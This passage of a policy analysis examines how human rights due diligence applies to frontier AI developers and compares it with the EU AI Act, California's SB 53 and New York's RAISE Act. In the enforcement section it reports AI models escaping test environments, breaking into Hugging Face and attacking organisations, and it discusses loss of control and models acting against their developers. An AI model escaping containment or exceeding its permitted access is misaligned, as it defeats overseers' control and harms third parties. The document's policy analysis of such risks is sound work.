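- suppliers of inputs, such as data, data labelling, computing power, hardware and capital
- companies that design, build, test, release or run AI systems
- companies that use AI in their own business, such as a bank that screens loan applications with it

A company can belong to several groups at once. The new guidance does not cover mining or hardware manufacturing, which the OECD leaves to separate documents.

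Most of the OECD's practical advice is for companies that build and run AI systems, including frontier developers. The OECD suggests that a developer train a smaller model if it isn't confident that it can train a safe one at the planned size. Before release, the developer should examine foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. It should also protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone with a copy of them can run the model. It should have criteria for flagging risky sales and investigate flagged customers before approving them. If severe harm is occurring or significant harm is imminent, it should stop developing and deploying the system until it can manage the risk.

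A developer that did all this would probably make some different decisions. But much of the advice is only to "consider" a measure, so a developer that considers a smaller model and then trains the large one has arguably followed it.

The OECD calls its approach "risk-agnostic". Its guidance does not list all of AI's harms, partly so that it won't go out of date. OECD Watch, which had lobbied for a stronger text for two years, calls this a serious gap. It also objects that the guidance fails to single out governments, especially repressive ones, as users of AI, and does not specify where other AI standards fall short on consultation and remedy. Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* reports that the trade unions' advisory committee to the OECD similarly complained that the guidance lacks advice on specific risks such as labour abuses.

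The criticism is fair, if slightly overstated. The guidance includes a short list of high-risk uses from other frameworks, including recruitment, police surveillance and weapons development. It also advises companies to consider leaving places where they cannot respect human rights. But it offers little advice on how to treat a government as a customer, although governments can do things to people that an employer or a bank cannot.

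### Who should do what

The UN human rights office has put more of the burden on states. In June 2026, it recommended that they require human rights impact assessments, independent audits and monitoring of AI systems in use, according to CADE's summary, *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*. If nobody can effectively reduce a system's risk, the office says states should refrain from using it or prohibit the use. The office also wants states to remove legal barriers to justice, including excessive claims of trade secrecy, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*. Removing those barriers would help a rejected job applicant who needs a developer's records.

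In its report the previous year, the office addressed companies more directly. It told them to carry out due diligence throughout an AI system's life, set up effective complaint channels and consult the people affected, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre.

Neither report settles which company should fix a particular fault. BSR's *A Human Rights Assessment of the Generative AI Value Chain* (2025) goes further by dividing the work among five kinds of participant.

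| Participant | What it can do | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Remove biased or private data, treat labellers fairly | May not know how others will use the data |
| Developer of the underlying model | Test and train the model, decide how to release it | Is often several steps from the user |
| Firm that builds a product on the model | Test the product for its purpose, add filters | May lack money or information about the model |
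| Organisation that deploys the product | Train staff, check results | May lack the skill to fix a technical fault |
| Individual user | Use the product with care | May not understand its flaws, or may intend harm |

BSR argues that a developer can't, and sometimes shouldn't, remove every risk from the underlying model. A chatbot for schoolchildren should never write "I will kill you", but a novelist's writing tool may need to. BSR's members include Google, Meta and Microsoft, which benefit from a limited view of developers' responsibility, but the example is sound.

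The argument is weaker when one company fills several of these roles. BSR points out that OpenAI supplies some of the data for ChatGPT, develops the model, builds the product and runs it for the public. OpenAI therefore can't argue that it is too far removed from ChatGPT's users.

BSR also recommends a single point of contact to coordinate any remedy that needs several companies to cooperate, so that they can't send the victim from one to another. The applicant would then have one company to write to, although BSR's general rule doesn't specify which.

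### A model release, step by step

Suppose a developer plans to release a new frontier model in six weeks and run it on its own servers. A software firm wants to use the model to rank job applicants. The interior ministry of a country that jails opposition activists wants to use it to search intercepted messages. The developer's tests show that the new model gives better advice on handling dangerous viruses than the previous one.

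The developer starts with its policies and management. Its board sets limits on the risks it will tolerate and names a manager who can delay the release. The OECD recommends matching staff incentives to the policy, so the sales team's bonus for signing the ministry should depend on what the ministry does.

Next, the developer identifies the possible harms. All three uses appear on the OECD's high-risk list, so it can't easily claim to have overlooked them. It consults groups that represent older workers, exiled activists and specialists in biological weapons.

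It must also work out how it would be involved in each harm. In an OECD example, a company sells employee-monitoring software to a warehouse operator that has already been in trouble for union-busting. The operator uses the software to find and dismiss union organisers. The seller contributes to the harm because it designed the product for a use that was likely to hurt people, left out adequate safeguards and sold it to a customer with a bad record. If a university obtained the same software for research and used it to secretly monitor its staff, the seller would not be contributing to the harm, because it had no reason to expect this use.

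The ministry looks much more like the warehouse operator than the university. If the developer's engineers adapted the model to the ministry's files, the developer couldn't successfully argue that it didn't design the model for surveillance. Even if they didn't, that argument is weak once the ministry has explained what it wants.

The developer would probably contribute to harm from the hiring tool if it released a biased model without testing it. It might also contribute to a biological attack if its safeguards were poor, since the OECD connects unaddressed risks in a product's design with both contribution and linkage.

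### Measuring bias in a model's answers

The developer can measure part of the hiring risk before release. *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (Raman, Chabot and Popken, 2025) proposes a method with three stages. The evaluator first picks a real use and the tasks within it that could affect somebody's rights. She then designs measures of how often the model gives a harmful answer, how bad the answer is and which groups it hurts most. Finally, she interprets the results for each right, considering how often people would use the model for that task and whether somebody could correct the mistake.

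Raman and colleagues tried this on political journalism. They had five models write about Donald Trump's false claim, in a September 2024 presidential debate, that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating people's pets. They identified three ways an article could damage readers' right of access to information. It could repeat the claim without saying it was false, leave it out or play it down, or deny it without evidence. An article that left the claim out might pass an ordinary accuracy test. The researchers also had to consider Haitians, whom a careless article could hurt more than other readers.

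The same method suits the hiring tool. Suppose the developer gives the model 10,000 pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's age, and the model recommends 30% of the younger applicants for interview but only 24% of the older ones. A gap that large across 10,000 pairs would almost never occur by chance. If employers use tools built on the model to screen two million older applicants a year and follow its recommendations, about 120,000 of those applicants will miss an interview because of their age.

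The gap of six percentage points is measured, but the two million is a guess, because the developer can see how heavily a customer uses the model without knowing what for. The software firm's instructions to the model could also widen or narrow the gap, so somebody has to test the finished product as well. Raman and colleagues leave the possibility of remedy out of their measurements because it also depends on the organisation using the model. For example, an employer can reconsider rejected applications only if it has kept them.

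Tests reveal much less about the risk of a biological attack. The developer can count how often the model answers dangerous questions, and can check whether it helps amateurs do better at a harmless laboratory task. The developer can't measure how many people want to cause an epidemic, or test whether they could get the materials and avoid the police.

These unknowns can change the estimate of expected harm a thousandfold. Suppose an attack would kill 100,000 people. If the release raises the yearly chance of such an attack by one in a thousand, it adds an expected 100 deaths a year. If it raises the chance by one in a million, it adds an expected one death every ten years. The developer's tests might be consistent with either figure.

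### Ranking the three risks

| Risk | Severity | Likelihood | Rank | Where the inputs are guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with a biological weapon | Possibly mass death, impossible to undo | Unknown, perhaps very low | 1 | Chance of an attack, number of deaths |
| Surveillance by the ministry | Prison or worse for some, hard to undo | High, given the ministry's record | 2 | Number of people watched and arrested |
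| Discriminatory hiring advice | Lost jobs for many, partly reversible | High, and testable | 3 | Number of applicants affected |

Under the Guiding Principles, the biological risk clearly comes first. It is the gravest and hardest to reverse, and it could affect the most people. Because severity outranks likelihood, the developer can rank it first without knowing how probable it is.

The OECD's wording for AI is looser. It has companies consider severity and likelihood together. If a company faces a rare but terrible risk and a common but lesser one, the OECD expects it to monitor both and respond to whichever it considers more significant at the time. A developer could use this to put the hiring tool first, because it has proof of that harm and can fix it cheaply.

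Ranking the other two risks requires judgment. Prison is worse than a missed interview, but the hiring tool might affect far more people, and neither standard has a formula for weighing how grave a harm is against how many people it affects. The ranking may not matter much in practice, because refusing the ministry takes no engineers away from correcting the age bias.

### What the developer does about them

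The developer can retrain the model to reduce the age gap and share its test results with the software firm. It can turn the ministry down, or offer a version that won't search messages. For the biological risk, it can add filters, limit the relevant functions to laboratories it has vetted, and delay the release until outside specialists have tried to get past the filters.

It then tracks the results. Repeating the paired applications every few months would show whether the age gap has returned. Tracking the ministry is much harder if the model runs on the ministry's own computers, where the developer may see nothing. Microsoft had this problem with its Israeli military customer.

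The developer should publish what it found and did. The OECD allows it to withhold information for security reasons, which is sensible here because a full account of what the filters miss would help an attacker. But the public would then have to trust the developer's word on the highest-ranked risk, unless independent evaluators could see the evidence.

Remedy becomes less useful as harm becomes more severe. An older applicant can have her application reconsidered or receive compensation, but an activist can't get back his years in prison and may never learn that a model picked out his messages. If a biological attack killed 100,000 people, compensation of $1 million per death would come to $100 billion, more than three times the $30 billion annual sales of the developer in the earlier example on fines. The threat of having to pay compensation is a weaker deterrent when the company couldn't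 afford it.

### Can anyone consult the victims or foresee the uses?

Consultation is central to due diligence, but an AI developer can't interview the victims of an epidemic that hasn't happened. Both the OECD and BSR accept independent experts as a substitute when a company can't reach the people affected. Experts are a good substitute for finding the danger. A clothing retailer has to talk to seamstresses because they know about the night shift and its managers may not. The future victims of an epidemic have no such knowledge, so a virologist can tell the developer more.

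Consulting experts is a poor answer to the question of who may accept the risk, because a virologist, for example, can estimate a danger but has no authority to accept it for everybody else. If almost anyone could be a victim, the closest thing to consulting them is probably a decision by an elected legislature, which a company can't arrange for itself.

A related objection is that a general-purpose model has too many uses for anyone to examine. The OECD acknowledges that a developer may be linked to harm through thousands of customers. It therefore recommends looking for the areas of greatest risk first, with a short questionnaire for every system and a deeper review only where the answers are worrying. Banks and exporters already screen customers in similar ways. This should be enough to identify the hiring firm and the ministry.

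Human rights due diligence won't catch every risk. BSR notes that models sometimes develop abilities their developers don't know about, and developers can't screen customers for a use that nobody has imagined. The usual answer is to continue due diligence after release and correct problems as they are discovered, which is reasonable if the early harm is limited and reversible. This process works tolerably well if a model offends a few hundred people before it is updated, but the update comes too late if a user has already released a virus.

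Research ICT Africa's *Human Rights at the drawing board* (2026) reports that at a UN panel in Geneva in July 2026, the OECD maintained that companies already have the structure they need for due diligence and that the problem is implementing and enforcing it consistently. The research group itself complains that due diligence turns into a compliance exercise that ends before the product arrives. Better enforcement would help with that, and with the hiring tool and the ministry, but it would not show how likely a biological attack is.

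### What if the weights are public, or the harm comes before release?

The OECD suggests using essential services such as updates, support and servers as leverage after a sale. A developer that publishes its model's weights loses most of this leverage, because anyone can remove the safeguards and pass on the altered copy. BSR concludes that the developer can then do almost nothing.

The best reply is that publishing the weights is the developer's own act, so it should do its due diligence before that decision instead of relying on leverage later. The severity rule supports this, since the developer can't recall the copies. The developer could first offer access through its servers, study how people misuse the model, and then decide whether to publish. But BSR says openness lets outside researchers examine a model and find faults, and a sound assessment has to count what they would lose if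 the weights were withheld.

Harm may also occur inside the company before there is any product. An employee might use an unreleased model for an attack, a spy might steal it, or the model might act against its developers' instructions while helping with their research. The method covers this in principle, because the Guiding Principles apply to everything a company does, not just what it sells. The OECD tells developers to consider theft and internal misuse during development. It also recommends a programme to detect insider threats and a mechanism to shut down a system that behaves in unintended ways.

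Due diligence is weak at detecting problems inside an AI laboratory. It depends heavily on outsiders, as the German companies' reports showed, but there are no customers or neighbours inside a laboratory to notice problems and complain. The developer has to rely on its own monitoring, on staff who are willing to speak up, and on any evaluators it lets in. The OECD recommends whistleblower procedures, but a company-run procedure is least reliable when the company's managers are the problem.

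### How much risk is too much?

The method doesn't specify a level of risk at which a company must stop. The OECD asks each company to set its own limits, and says to stop when significant harm is imminent or severe harm is already happening. Stopping when a biological attack is imminent is too late, because the model has already helped the attacker by the time the developer knows that somebody is about to release a virus.

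Supporters of the method can correctly reply that ranking harms by severity puts irreversible mass harm first, and that the right to life covers such harm. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights includes the right to life, and Raman and colleagues connect AI safety research with the rights to life, health and security. A developer therefore can't dismiss catastrophic risk as outside the scope of human rights, or spend its whole safety budget on preventing rude answers while neglecting biological risks.

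But ranking a risk first doesn't settle whether to accept it. The developer could give the biological risk most of its safety staff, install good filters, consult specialists and still believe that the release carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of 100,000 deaths. It would have followed the ranking, and under a duty to take adequate steps, its lawyers could argue that it may go ahead. A court would find little basis in either standard for rejecting that argument.

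The guidance on benefits makes this harder. BSR, following the Guiding Principles, says that a product's benefits don't excuse a company's refusal to address its risks. The OECD suggests that a company choosing a safeguard should weigh it against the benefits of using the system. Suppose the same model would help researchers develop vaccines. A strict filter might block some of their work, and the developer needs to know how much of that loss is acceptable. BSR advises restricting each right no more than necessary and using the least intrusive restriction that achieves the purpose. This helps a developer choose between two filters, and would favour giving checked laboratories more access than the public. It doesn't resolve what to do if even the best filter leaves a serious risk.

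The UN human rights office recommends that states prohibit uses whose risks nobody can effectively reduce. This comes closer to a stopping rule but leaves open how much reduction is enough. Some AI laws and company frameworks try to answer this with thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Companies could use such thresholds in due diligence, but the method itself doesn't provide them.

### Does competition punish the careful developer?

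A developer that delays its model for a month to improve the filters may lose customers to a rival. The OECD argues that responsible companies gain trust, and that business customers increasingly check how suppliers manage AI risks. This is plausible for the hiring tool, because an employer that buys a biased product may be sued and will pay to avoid that. It is much less plausible for the biological risk, because an employer bears only a tiny part of the danger of an epidemic and so gains almost nothing by choosing a model that is slightly less likely to help cause one.

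Developers could agree on common precautions. Competition law limits what rivals may agree, but the OECD says that credible joint initiatives on responsible conduct usually don't break it. It advises companies to be open about these initiatives and to consult the authorities if in doubt. A shared test for dangerous biological advice should be fairly easy to defend. An agreement to delay new models would be riskier, because rivals that jointly hold back a product can look like a cartel. The agreement also couldn't bind a developer that refused to join, or protect its members from a government that punishes companies for refusing its demands, as Anthropic was punished in a dispute over military use.

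A duty that applies to every developer would answer the objection better than any voluntary standard. But if the duty required only adequate steps and set no common limit on risk, a cautious developer could still fall a month behind a rival that judged the same risk acceptable.

### Which harms the method can deal with

The method works best for the workers and communities who supply what goes into a model. They exist before the harm occurs, they can describe their conditions, and a developer can use its contracts to improve those conditions. The OECD gives the example of a company that buys labelled medical images from a supplier whose workers suffer psychologically from the job. At first the buyer is only linked to the harm, but if it keeps buying and does nothing, it may come to contribute to the harm and so owe a remedy. The method remains hard to apply to metal from distant mines.

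The method also works reasonably well for harms to users of a model that the developer runs itself. The developer can test the model's answers, see patterns across millions of conversations and change the system within days. Some of these harms are irreversible; the OECD's example is a chatbot that recommends self-harm. But they recur often enough for a developer to learn from early warnings, so it can prevent later cases even if it doesn't prevent the first.

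How well due diligence protects people from harm caused by a customer's use of a model depends on what the developer can find out. The developer can measure age bias in hiring advice and refuse to serve a ministry with a known record of abuses, but it can do little about a customer who hides their purpose, runs the model on private computers or removes the safeguards from a published copy.

Human rights due diligence is least suited to large-scale misuse and loss of control. Companies improve their due diligence by repeatedly finding harms, correcting their practices and hearing complaints, but the first clear evidence that they have failed to prevent a catastrophe may be the catastrophe itself. The method can still make a developer investigate the danger, prioritize it over lesser ones and keep records that others can check. Someone outside the company would have to set a limit on the risk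 and have the power to stop a release that exceeds it.

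## What would due diligence add to rules written for AI?

The EU, California and New York have passed laws aimed at the large-scale risks that due diligence handles worst. Under all three, developers largely decide how much risk to accept, although the European Commission can force a model off the market as a last resort. A due diligence duty would cover suppliers' workers, whom these laws leave out, and could give people a better way to complain and seek remedy. It would also repeat much of the paperwork these laws require, and it would not limit how much risk developers can accept.

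### The three laws

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. The act presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires the developer to test such a model, including by trying to break its safeguards. The developer must also assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

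A Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. Companies that don't sign must still obey the act and show in some other way that they do.

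A developer that signs the safety chapter must define in advance how much risk it will accept, and must not go ahead with a model that exceeds that level. This requirement is closer to a stopping rule than anything in the Guiding Principles or the OECD's guidance. But the developer chooses the level, so a less cautious company can comply by choosing a higher one.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10^26 operations to train. They have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law addresses catastrophes, such as a single incident in which a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The state's attorney general can seek up to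 $1 million for each violation, which is about 18 minutes of revenue for a developer with $30 billion in annual sales.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature amend it to bring it closer to California's law, and the amendments removed the ban. Developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, but neither state's law allows officials to block a release.

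### How fundamental rights moved down the list

The AI Act's definition of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights, but the Code's drafters disagreed about how much attention developers had to give them. From the first draft, the Code divided risks into two tiers. The March 2025 draft changed the lower tier from "additional" to optional. That tier included discrimination, sexual images of children, and risks to privacy and freedom of expression.

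In *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*, Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025) argued against this change. Caroli had worked on the act in the European Parliament, and the other two belonged to the Code's working group of almost 1,000 people. They argued that a model can create a systemic risk because so many people use it, even if it is not unusually capable. They also pointed out that developers are often the only ones who can check their training data for abusive images. They warned that under the draft, a company like the Chinese developer DeepSeek could sign the Code and do nothing about biased answers.

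The drafters' reasons are known mainly through their critics. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues understood them to argue that human rights risks do not come mostly from "high-impact capabilities", the act's term for what the most advanced models can do. A participant at a workshop on the draft also spoke of reducing the burden on companies so that Europe would not miss out on innovation.

The first reason has some basis in the act, which defines systemic risk as specific to those capabilities. A small, old model can mark down older job applicants as easily as a new one can, and another part of the act regulates hiring software. But the definition also refers to a model's reach and effects on fundamental rights, so making those rights optional was hard to reconcile with that definition.

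The final Code is a compromise. Every developer that signs the safety chapter must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It must also consider whether its model creates other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, and treat any it finds like the four. A developer therefore has to consider discrimination, but if it decides that its model's age bias isn't systemic, it has no further duty under the Code to address that bias. That decision is open to challenge, since the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists threats to fundamental rights among the large-scale harms that developers of the most advanced models must address.

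After people used Grok to undress women and children in photographs, European legislators chose a specific ban over a broader duty to assess. Amendments to the AI Act in 2026 banned AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent, or child abuse material, from 2 December 2026. A regulator can enforce a ban like this more easily than a duty to consider discrimination, but the ban's start date was eleven months after the images appeared.

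### The Commission's first four months of enforcement

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents, test a model and order a developer to reduce a risk. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions about Article 55 for developers of the most advanced models. It asked how they stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright, Euractiv reports in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs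 pratiques de sécurité*.

Two incidents from the summer have become the main test of these powers. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order", and added that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

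Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and made formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In November the Commission asked for more. Its questions, listed in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), covered the number of incidents, their effects in the EU and what the companies had since changed. Formal investigations could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission said on the record only that it was assessing the replies. Four months after its powers took effect, it had apparently not ordered any changes or imposed any fines under these rules.

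Legal doubt may explain some of the caution. The act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers told reporters in October that it therefore doesn't cover the incidents. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. The Commission could also cite Article 55, which covers risks that stem from a model's development. If the lawyers are right, Europe's main law on loss of control doesn't apply before a model goes on the market, which is when both of these losses of control happened.

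The AI Office also has trouble checking what developers tell it. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three campaign groups and several researchers complained that the most demanding duties rest on the companies' own declarations. They want the EU to verify claims about computing power and test results. The office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is slightly fewer than Germany's regulator had left for its weakened supply chain act. The AI Office may also be open to the kind of political pressure that stopped most German inspections, because it is part of the Commission, which negotiates with the United States over trade.

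### The rights assessment that developers don't have to make

The AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from some organisations that use AI, but not from those that develop models. In *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, an expert note for EU-funded researchers, Mantelero (2026) traces this kind of assessment back to the UN Guiding Principles.

Article 27 places the duty on certain "deployers" of high-risk systems. These are mainly public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and banks and insurers that use AI to assess creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. Before using a system, the deployer must describe its planned use, the people it could affect and the harm they might suffer. It must also plan for human supervision and complaints, and notify a national authority of the results.

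A city council that used AI to rank job applicants would have to make this assessment. An ordinary private employer using the same software would not, although other rules require the firm that sells the software to manage the software's risks to fundamental rights. The act would not apply at all to a foreign interior ministry that searches activists' messages in its own country.

The assessments were due to start in August 2026, but this year's amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027. The European Commission is inviting comments on a draft standard questionnaire until 15 January 2027 (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). Governments may still not be ready to do much with the completed questionnaires. By March 2026, only eight member countries had named the single contact point for market supervision that was due the previous August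 (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

Putting the duty on deployers makes sense because a council knows who applies for its jobs and a model developer does not. But if the council finds that the model marks down older applicants, it can't retrain the model. It can stop using the model or complain to its supplier, but one council has little leverage over OpenAI or Google. A due diligence duty on the developer would require the company that can fix the fault to look for it too.

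### Thresholds that developers set for themselves

The leading developers had their own safety frameworks before any of these laws applied. In each framework, the developer names a dangerous capability, such as giving real help to somebody making a biological weapon, and decides which test results would show that a model has it. The developer also decides in advance which safeguards such a model would need. If tests show that a new model has the capability, or the developer can't rule it out, the framework requires those safeguards before release.

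These frameworks have changed decisions. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter filters and better protection against theft because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic adopted these safeguards although no law required them at the time and the filters blocked some of its customers' legitimate questions.

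Anthropic now has two frameworks. Its Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary and covers chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that act against their developers' intentions in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research. Its Frontier Compliance Framework, written for SB 53 and other laws, covers almost exactly the four risks that the European Code requires developers to address. The company says it also studies discrimination and child safety, but neither has a threshold that would delay a release.

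A company can also withdraw a voluntary promise. In 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause training more powerful models if it couldn't guarantee adequate safeguards. It dropped this commitment in February 2026 and began to separate what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Its stated reasons were that a pause by one careful developer would let less careful ones set the pace, that tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that governments had not acted as it had hoped. It promised instead to publish regular reports on its models' risks, with outside review.

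OpenAI loosened its framework in April 2025, when it stopped setting a separate threshold for persuasion. It also said it might relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable ones.

Anthropic's argument about competition is reasonable, but the revision shows that a self-chosen limit offers little protection once it becomes expensive to keep. SB 53 only partly solves this problem. A developer must follow its published framework, but it may rewrite the framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

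### Amodei's proposals

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since asked for laws that would bind all the leading developers. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, and independent evaluators inside the companies with access similar to that of employees. A developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The government could block a training run it considered too dangerous, but Amodei does not want a general pause.

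Few people outside Anthropic have welcomed the plan, according to Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already objected to Amodei's first essay on the subject in September. Karpf agreed that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and asked whether the industry should police itself at all. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everybody does their job.

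Anthropic's interest in the outcome is a good reason to read the plan's details closely but a weaker reason to reject it, because the government would be able to block Anthropic's training as well as its competitors'. That power would go further than SB 53 or the RAISE Act. But none of Amodei's five principles covers suppliers' workers or compensation for people a model has harmed.

### Who decides, who checks and who can sue

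| | EU AI Act and Code | California and New York | Due diligence under the CSDDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms covered | Four large-scale risks, plus any others the developer finds to be systemic | Catastrophes | Harm to people's rights by the company and its suppliers; harm to users is disputed |
| Who sets the acceptable level of risk | The developer | The developer | Nobody; the company ranks harms by severity |
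| Who checks | The AI Office, and outside evaluators for some models | State officials, mostly from the developer's own reports | National regulators |
| Who can stop a release | The Commission, as a last resort | Nobody outside the company | A national regulator, if the release breaches the directive |
| Who can complain | Anyone, about the developer's own products; staff and firms that build on a model, about the model | Staff; in California, the public can report serious incidents | Affected people, unions and campaign groups |
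| Who can sue | Nobody can claim damages under the act itself | The state; in California, staff punished for speaking up | Victims, where national law allows it |

The clearest addition would be coverage of suppliers. Nothing in Article 55, SB 53 or the RAISE Act would have helped the Kenyan workers who read descriptions of child abuse for about $2 an hour. Anthropic already has a code of conduct that requires its suppliers to respect labour and human rights and to hold their own suppliers to the same standards. But clothing brands had such codes for years while their factories kept false records. Under the CSDDD, Anthropic would have to find out whether suppliers follow its code, and act if they don't.

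Due diligence would also give affected people a larger role. The AI Office has an online form for complaints about products such as ChatGPT, a channel for firms that build on other companies' models, and another for whistleblowers. People can use these to report a problem to the regulator, but the channels don't oblige the developer to answer the person who complained. Under the CSDDD, the developer would have to act on a well-founded complaint. Users would benefit only if courts count a chatbot's answers as part of the developer's own operations. A job applicant rejected by software that the developer's customer uses would probably gain nothing.

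Other laws already provide some remedies, which weakens the case for using due diligence to provide them. The Commission withdrew its proposed AI liability directive in 2025, but from 9 December 2026, new EU rules on defective products cover software, including AI. People can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm and damaged property without proving the developer was careless. The rules don't cover discrimination or a data labeller's unpaid wages. A due diligence law could fill that gap, but the amended CSDDD leaves the rules on damages to each country, so victims in some countries may get no compensation under it.

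Less obviously, due diligence could also add duties that apply before an AI system is released. The Guiding Principles have no exemption for research, and the CSDDD covers a company's own operations without mentioning one. If an AI agent escaped during a test and published thousands of people's private messages, the developer could hardly argue that its due diligence duties began only at release. This reasoning applies only to incidents that harm people's rights, so it would not cover a break-in that exposed only a company's source code.

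### What it would repeat, and what it can't supply

Much of the rest would duplicate the Code, which already requires a developer to decide who is responsible for risk, the first of the OECD's six steps. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) divides this responsibility into four jobs: overseeing a risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring how it is managed, and independently checking that management. The developer must give the people who do these jobs enough money, information and computing power. A due diligence regulator would learn very little by asking for another chart of managers and committees. The same is true of misuse assessments, incident reports and protection against theft.

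The obvious solution is for the regulators to accept one set of documents and divide the questions between them. The AI Office has the technical staff to judge whether a filter stops dangerous biological advice. National due diligence regulators probably won't, so they would do better to concentrate on data labour, discrimination and complaints. The risk is that each regulator assumes the other is dealing with a harm that isn't clearly assigned to either, such as a chatbot that worsens a user's delusions.

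Due diligence can't settle how much risk is acceptable, which the AI laws leave to developers. Suppose one developer accepts up to a one-in-a-thousand chance of a catastrophe and its rival accepts only one in ten thousand. Both could comply with the Code if they justified their limits to the AI Office's satisfaction. A public authority would have to set the limit, or at least reject the looser one. The closest thing to that so far is the Commission's power to withdraw a model.

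### Would a second regime favour the largest companies?

Compliance has fixed costs, which a large company can spread over more sales. If a second set of rules cost every developer $10 million a year, that would be 0.03% of revenue for a company with $30 billion in sales, 2% for one with $500 million and 10% for one with $100 million. The $10 million is a guess, but the pattern would be the same for any fixed cost.

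Some evidence suggests that European rules have worked this way. When the EU's privacy law took effect in 2018, websites quickly cut the number of outside technology firms they used by about 15% and were more likely to keep the largest, such as Google. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that this made the market more concentrated, although most of the effect had faded by the end of the year.

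The objection is weaker against the CSDDD, since its turnover threshold exempts the smaller companies in this example. The directive may still affect them indirectly, because a large European manufacturer that buys their models has to examine its suppliers. But the 2026 amendments limit what the manufacturer can ask them. Studies of the French law also found no lasting damage to covered companies' profits, so any advantage to their exempt competitors was probably small.

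Exempting small companies from due diligence makes sense for data labour, where a developer with few sales probably buys little labelling and has little leverage over the supplier. It makes much less sense for biological weapons, because a model from a company with 50 employees could help an attacker as much as one from Google. The AI Act is better suited to this risk because its rules depend on the computing power used to train a model instead of the developer's revenue. A small company that trains a very powerful model should pay to test it, even if testing takes a larger share of its income than it would of Google's.
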